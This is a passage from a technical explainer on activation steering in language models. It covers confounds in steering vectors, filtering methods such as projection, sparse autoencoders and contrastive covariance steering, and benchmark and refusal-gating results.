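This design contrasts refusal wording and uses the same harmless requests on both sides, so the harmfulness of a request can't enter the vector. That is an advantage over vectors from AdvBench and Alpaca. But the researchers wrote the refusals, so the activations come from a model reading the start of a refusal, and they may differ from the activations of a model deciding to refuse.

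The wording of the openings also introduces confounds. The samples that Kasliwal and colleagues print include "I must politely decline" for refusal and "Absolutely! I'd be delighted" for compliance. All five compliance samples contain an exclamation mark, and none of the five refusals does. If the other openings are similar, the vector contains the whole difference between enthusiasm and regret, and adding more requests won't remove it. The researchers could separate tone from refusal by writing cheerful refusals and reluctant acceptances, then crossing those as well.

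A larger design could also separate refusal from harmfulness. The researcher would cross both harmful and harmless requests with both kinds of opening and compute four averages. Let $m_{HR}$ and $m_{HC}$ be the averages for harmful requests with refusal and compliance openings, and $m_{BR}$ and $m_{BC}$ those for harmless (benign) requests. Then

$$s_{\text{refusal}}=\tfrac12\big[(m_{HR}-m_{HC})+(m_{BR}-m_{BC})\big]$$

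contains no average effect of harmfulness. The difference between the two brackets is just as useful, because it shows whether refusing a harmful request moves the activation in a different direction from refusing a harmless one. If it does, the average may reverse the behaviour on some inputs, even with perfect balance.

### Subtracting a known direction

Sometimes the confound is known but every example of the behaviour has it. A researcher can then estimate the confound's direction $u$ from other data, scale it to length 1 and delete the steering vector's component along it, as Xenos and colleagues did with their planted topic:

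$$s'=s-(s\cdot u)\,u$$

To see what this does to the behaviour, let the behaviour's direction $v$ also have length 1, and let the cosine between $v$ and $u$ be $c$. If the steering vector is $s=v+0.9u$, as in the chemistry example, then $s\cdot u=c+0.9$, and

$$s'=v+0.9u-(c+0.9)u=v-c\,u$$

The 0.9 no longer appears, so the deletion removes the confound whatever its size. But it also subtracts $c$ units of $u$ that were not part of the confound. The remaining vector has length $\sqrt{1-c^2}$, which is also its cosine with $v$.

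| Cosine between behaviour and confound | Cosine with the behaviour before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | 0.93 | 0.71 |

With these numbers, deletion makes the vector less accurate once the cosine between the behaviour and the confound exceeds about 0.48. Deletion can still be worthwhile if the confound does harm, since a vector with less of the behaviour may be better than one that changes the topic. But steering will probably require a higher strength, and the vector pushes further away from the confound as $c$ increases.

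Removing the harmfulness direction from a refusal vector might change the vector very little. Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2, at which the vector left after removal would be almost identical to the original. However, they measured the two directions at different tokens. A researcher who extracts the refusal vector at the end of the template needs the harmfulness direction at that same token, where the two may be more similar.

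She must also estimate $u$ from examples in which the behaviour stays constant, such as harmful and harmless requests that the model answers. Suppose instead that some refusals slip in, so her estimate points along $u+\beta v$, and suppose that $u$ and $v$ are orthogonal with length 1. Deleting this direction from $v+u$ leaves

$$s'=\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta^2}\,(v-\beta u)$$

With $\beta=0.2$, the direction is still close to $v$ (a cosine of 0.98), but the vector keeps only 77% of its component along the behaviour. With $\beta=1$, nothing remains, because the estimated confound is the steering vector itself. This would happen if she estimated harmfulness from the same refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones.

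She could instead subtract only the excess. If she knows that the imbalance contributed $0.9u$, then $s-0.9u=v$, which keeps all of the behaviour whatever the angle between $u$ and $v$. But she needs to know the size of the confound as well as its direction. If she overestimates the size and subtracts $1.2u$, she gets $v-0.3u$, which adds a push of 0.3 away from chemistry.

### Filters for unknown confounds

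Jorgensen and colleagues' mean-centring subtracts the average activation over a broad sample of text, so it needs no labels for confounds. However, any confound that distinguishes the behaviour's examples from that sample stays in the vector. The subtraction can also remove part of the behaviour if the sample resembles the target. For instance, an anger vector centred on other emotions loses whatever all the emotions have in common. Mean-centring is now mostly a first step in other methods.

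Another option uses neutral text to guess which directions are irrelevant. The researcher collects activations from texts that don't show the behaviour and finds the directions $e_1,\dots,e_m$ along which they vary most, using principal component analysis. She then deletes all of these from the steering vector:

$$s'=s-\sum_{j=1}^{m}(s\cdot e_j)\,e_j$$

If ordinary text varies mostly in features such as topic, style and length, and these are also the most likely confounds, a researcher can remove them without first identifying them.

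Variance is an unreliable guide to relevance, though. Suppose a confound with a direction of length 3 occurs in 1% of the neutral texts, while the behaviour, with a direction of length 1, occurs in 10% of them because the filtering was imperfect. The confound contributes a variance of $9\times0.01\times0.99=0.089$ and the behaviour contributes $0.1\times0.9=0.09$. If the two directions are orthogonal and nothing else varies along them, the method will delete the behaviour before the confound. A confound that never varies in the neutral text, such as the format of the contrast prompts, will stay in the vector however many directions the method removes.

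The number of directions to delete is also a judgement. Deleting 50 random directions out of 4,096 would reduce a vector's squared length by only about 1%, but the main directions of variation in text are not random. Behaviours like formality or sentiment vary a great deal in neutral text, so this filter is a poor choice for them.

### Filtering with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders offer a finer filter, because a researcher can inspect the features and delete the ones that look irrelevant. She should decompose the two sides before subtracting, as Mayne and colleagues proposed. If $\bar f_k^{+}$ and $\bar f_k^{-}$ are the average strengths of feature $k$ on each side and $d_k$ is its direction, then

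$$s=\sum_k\big(\bar f_k^{+}-\bar f_k^{-}\big)\,d_k+\big(\bar e^{+}-\bar e^{-}\big)$$

where $\bar e^{+}$ and $\bar e^{-}$ are the average reconstruction errors, the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to capture. To remove a feature, she subtracts its term from $s$. This takes out only the amount that the autoencoder attributes to that feature, so a behaviour that overlaps with it can survive. In this respect the method resembles subtracting the excess and avoids the cost of deleting a whole direction.

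The weak point is that the autoencoder might assign part of refusal to a feature that looks like "apologies" or "legal language", and deleting the feature would remove that part too. She would also have to read examples of each feature to decide which are irrelevant, so she would still have to recognise the confound, although she would no longer have to think of it in advance.

Rebuilding the vector from the features alone is riskier, because it discards the error term. Mayne and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Kharlapenko and others found that rebuilt task vectors performed much worse on tasks such as translating English into Spanish, and attributed this to high reconstruction error. Subtracting unwanted terms from the original vector keeps the error term.

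More recent work has made feature-based steering easier to evaluate but has not settled whether it removes confounds. Kaneko and colleagues add their steering vector to the features at all layers, then convert the result back into activations. Each conversion introduces some error, which carries into later layers. They therefore separate the effect of steering from that of reconstruction, and compare methods at strengths that change the model's output distribution by the same amount. The same controls would be useful for testing filtering. But their vector includes every feature that differs between the sets, so it would include a confound too.

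The 2025 paper that introduced AxBench found that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders" when the autoencoders' own features are used for steering. This doesn't rule out using sparse autoencoders to clean a difference of means, but it is a reason to compare any filtered vector with a simple one.

### Contrastive covariance steering

Xenos and colleagues use other concepts to decide which directions to remove. Their method, contrastive covariance steering, assumes that confounds such as topic or style vary within the texts for many concepts, while the target's own directions vary mainly within the target's texts. It needs a set of texts for the target and for each of several other concepts, but no labels for the confounds.

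1. Run the model on all the texts and average the activations over the tokens of each text. The texts for one concept form a class.
2. Compute the average $\mu_c$ of each class $c$, then the grand mean $\mu_G$, which is the unweighted average of the class averages. The target's displacement is $\delta_t=\mu_t-\mu_G$.
3. For each class, compute a scatter matrix around the grand mean:
$$S_c=\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c}(h_{c,i}-\mu_G)(h_{c,i}-\mu_G)^{\top}=\Sigma_c+\delta_c\delta_c^{\top}$$
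4. Subtract the average scatter of the other classes, $\mathcal N_t$, from that of the target, with a weight $r$:
$$A_t=S_t-\frac{r}{|\mathcal N_t|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal N_t}S_c$$
5. Take the $k$ leading eigenvectors of $A_t$ as the columns of a matrix $W_t$.
6. Project the displacement onto them to get the steering vector:
$$v_t=W_tW_t^{\top}\delta_t$$

Here $h_{c,i}$ is the activation for text $i$ in class $c$, $n_c$ is the number of texts in the class and $\Sigma_c$ is the within-class covariance. For any unit vector $x$, $x^{\top}S_cx$ is the average squared distance of the class from the grand mean along $x$. A direction therefore scores well if the target class's activations lie far from the grand mean along that direction and the other classes' activations lie close to it. The method needs no training beyond this calculation. It scales the final vector to length 1 and adds it at a single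 layer, with a strength set as a fraction of each token's activation length.

A small example shows why the weight $r$ matters. Suppose the activations vary in only two directions, the behaviour and a topic. The target's average lies 1 unit from the grand mean along the behaviour and 2 units along the topic, so the unfiltered displacement has a cosine of only 0.45 with the behaviour. Within the target class, the variances are 0.2 and 0.5. In the other classes, the average squared distance is 0.1 along the behaviour and 5 along the topic, with no correlation between the two. Then

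$$A_t=\begin{pmatrix}1.2&2\\2&4.5\end{pmatrix}-r\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\0&5\end{pmatrix}$$

The table gives the cosine between the behaviour and the filtered vector when $k=1$. The last column repeats the calculation for a topic that doesn't vary in the other classes, with the 5 replaced by 0.

| Weight $r$ | Topic varies in the other classes | Topic varies only in the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
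| 1 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

A larger weight removes nearly all of the topic's variation when the other classes share it. If the topic varies only in the target, the method treats it as a distinctive property of the target, and a larger weight makes the vector worse because the weight penalises only the behaviour. This should happen whenever the target's examples have a quirk that the other classes lack, such as a website's formatting or an apology that appears only in refusals. Adding a class that has the quirk without the behaviour fixes this, but the researcher has to know what the quirk is.

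The filter can also delete the behaviour. In the example, the behaviour's score is $1.2-0.1r$, which is negative when $r>12$. A real activation has thousands of dimensions, many of which hardly vary in any class and so score close to zero. These would rank above a behaviour with a negative score. If $k$ is too large, the filter removes too little. In the example, $k=2$ keeps both directions.

Related concepts make this loss more likely. Anger, contempt and disgust share some general unpleasantness, so a strong penalty on the other emotions would remove part of each. The weights Xenos and colleagues chose by cross-validation partly fit this. Across the three models, the weights for happiness were 10, 30 and 10. Those for contempt were 0, 0 and 0.3, and disgust got 0.3 each time. Fear and sadness don't fit as well, since each got a weight of 10 in one model and 0 in another. At a weight of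 0, the method doesn't use the scatter of the other classes.

### How well does it work?

Xenos and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using four benchmarks: AxBench concepts, five personality traits, seven emotions and TruthfulQA. The method beat all six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The table gives the results for Gemma. AxBench scores run from 0 to 2 and the others from 0 to 100.

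| Method | TruthfulQA | AxBench | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Prompting | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Difference of means | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Contrastive covariance, fixed $k=32$, $r=1$ | 89.3 | 0.70 | 76.5 | 88.7 |
| Contrastive covariance, tuned | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

On AxBench, the tuned method scored 75% to 151% higher than the difference of means, depending on the model, and 48% to 70% higher than the best other steering method. The gains were smaller elsewhere. For example, on personality in Llama, it scored 83.1 and the runner-up scored 82.9.

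A plain instruction to incorporate the concept still scored higher on AxBench than any vector, at 0.97 to 1.05 across the three models. Prompting is therefore still the better method for a researcher who only wants a model to talk about a topic such as fishing. However, the tuned method scored higher than prompting on the other three benchmarks.

Some of the advantage comes from tuning. The difference of means has only one setting, its strength, while contrastive covariance steering also has $k$ and $r$, which the researchers chose separately for each concept. On AxBench in Llama, the chosen weights ranged from 0.3 to 200. With one fixed setting for everything, the method's AxBench scores were 0.14 to 0.19 lower, and it beat all the others in 10 of 12 combinations. In Gemma, its personality score fell slightly below that of the difference of means, but it kept more than half of its AxBench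 gain (0.22 of 0.36), so tuning doesn't explain most of that gain.

The researchers also picked the steering strength with the best score on the AxBench evaluation prompts, which makes every steering method's results somewhat optimistic. The method's lead narrowed when they counted only answers above a fluency and relevance threshold of 1.6 out of 2. Its average gain over no steering fell from 404% to 91%, close to the 87% of a method based on principal components. Only 11 of the 50 concepts remained comparable at that threshold.

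In a study, 23 human raters scored 296 answers on ten concepts and ranked five conditions in the same order as the judge model did. Agreement on individual answers was weaker, with rank correlations of 0.55 for the presence of the concept and 0.19 for fluency, partly because the raters gave most answers full marks for fluency.

These benchmarks measure steering quality, so they can't show how much of the gain comes from removing confounds and how much from removing noise, which projection also does. A random vector in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would keep only 0.8% of its squared length when projected onto a random 32-dimensional subspace. Here the same texts determine both the subspace and the displacement, so the subspace isn't random, but projection should still remove some of the noise. The planted-topic experiment is the paper's only direct evidence that the method removes a confound.

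None of the four benchmarks covers refusal or sycophancy, for which researchers usually have two sets of text instead of many classes. With two classes, the grand mean lies halfway between them, so $\delta_o=-\delta_t$ for the other class $o$, and

$$A_t=\Sigma_t-r\,\Sigma_o+(1-r)\,\delta_t\delta_t^{\top}$$

At $r=1$, the last term vanishes, and the method selects directions along which the target set varies more than the other set, whether or not their averages differ. When $r$ is above 1, the method penalises the difference that the researcher wants. She would need a smaller weight or additional classes, such as answers in other tones and on other subjects.

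The method may still work with two sets. On TruthfulQA, which contrasts truthful sentences with untruthful ones, cross-validation chose $r=1$ in five of six cases, with good results. If those were the only two classes, the truthful sentences must have varied more than the untruthful ones along some useful part of the difference. There is no general reason to expect the same of refusal.

### One vector per kind of input

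None of these filters fixes an interaction. In the earlier example, the behaviour's direction was $d_1=(2.5,1)$ on half of the inputs and $d_2=(-0.5,-1)$ on the other half, and steering with the balanced average reversed the behaviour on the second half.

A researcher can instead compute one vector per kind of input and use a classifier to choose between them. If it always chooses correctly, the effects are $d_1\cdot d_1=7.25$ and $d_2\cdot d_2=1.25$, both positive. If it chooses wrongly, the effect is $d_1\cdot d_2=-2.25$. With an accuracy of $p$, the average effect on the second half is

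$$1.25\,p-2.25\,(1-p)=3.5\,p-2.25$$

which is positive above an accuracy of about 64%. At 90%, one input in ten gets the wrong vector and moves the wrong way, compared with half of them under the single average. The price is that each vector has fewer examples behind it. Splitting the data in two doubles the expected squared length of the noise, and every further split adds to it.

Conditional activation steering, which Lee, Padhi and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a simpler version with one steering vector and a gate. While the model reads the prompt, the method compares an activation from an early layer with a second vector that represents the kind of prompt to steer, and it adds the steering vector only if the cosine similarity between the two passes a threshold. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, Kasliwal and colleagues made the comparison at layer 6 with a threshold of 0.035 and steered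 layers 17 to 24.

They compared gated and ungated steering on refusal. The ungated vector should make a model refuse everything more often, because the crossed design removed all information about the request. A gate can restore that information. The table gives the percentage of harmless requests and of requests about crime that each model refused.

| Model | Harmless: ungated | Harmless: gated | Crime: ungated | Crime: gated |
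|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.0 | 1.8 | 84.6 | 81.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48.6 | 48.6 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.2 | 0.6 | 75.2 | 41.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 49.6 | 19.0 | 87.2 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22.2 | 3.8 | 86.0 | 77.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 68.0 | 19.4 | 90.2 | 78.4 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, the gate prevented nearly all of the extra refusals of harmless requests, with little downside. In Llama 3.2 1B, it changed nothing, presumably because it opened for every prompt. In Llama 3.2 3B, it stayed shut too often and lost about two thirds of the effect on requests about crime, since the unsteered model already refused 25.4% of them. The paper used both methods as baselines for its own proposal, which edits the model's weights. Each result comes from a single run.

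This experiment tests whether a gate can select which inputs to steer. It doesn't test reversals, which would require comparing how each input responds to the vector chosen for it. A gate can withhold a vector from inputs where the vector backfires, but it can't supply the right vector. A gate can also have confounds. If its training prompts about crime share a typical phrasing, it may open for that phrasing and miss a disguised request. Jailbreaks are a risk because they move harmful requests closer to harmless ones.

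Other methods let the change depend on the activation itself, so nobody has to define the kinds of input. Linear-AcT, one of the methods in Xenos and colleagues' comparison, multiplies each number in the activation by one constant and adds another. In Qwen, it scored higher than a fixed difference of means on AxBench (0.58 against 0.41) and personality (81.6 against 77.2) but lower on emotion (50.9 against 61.9). In Gemma, it tied on AxBench and scored lower on the other three benchmarks. Linear-AcT also acts on several layers at once, so its gains can't be credited to input-dependence alone.
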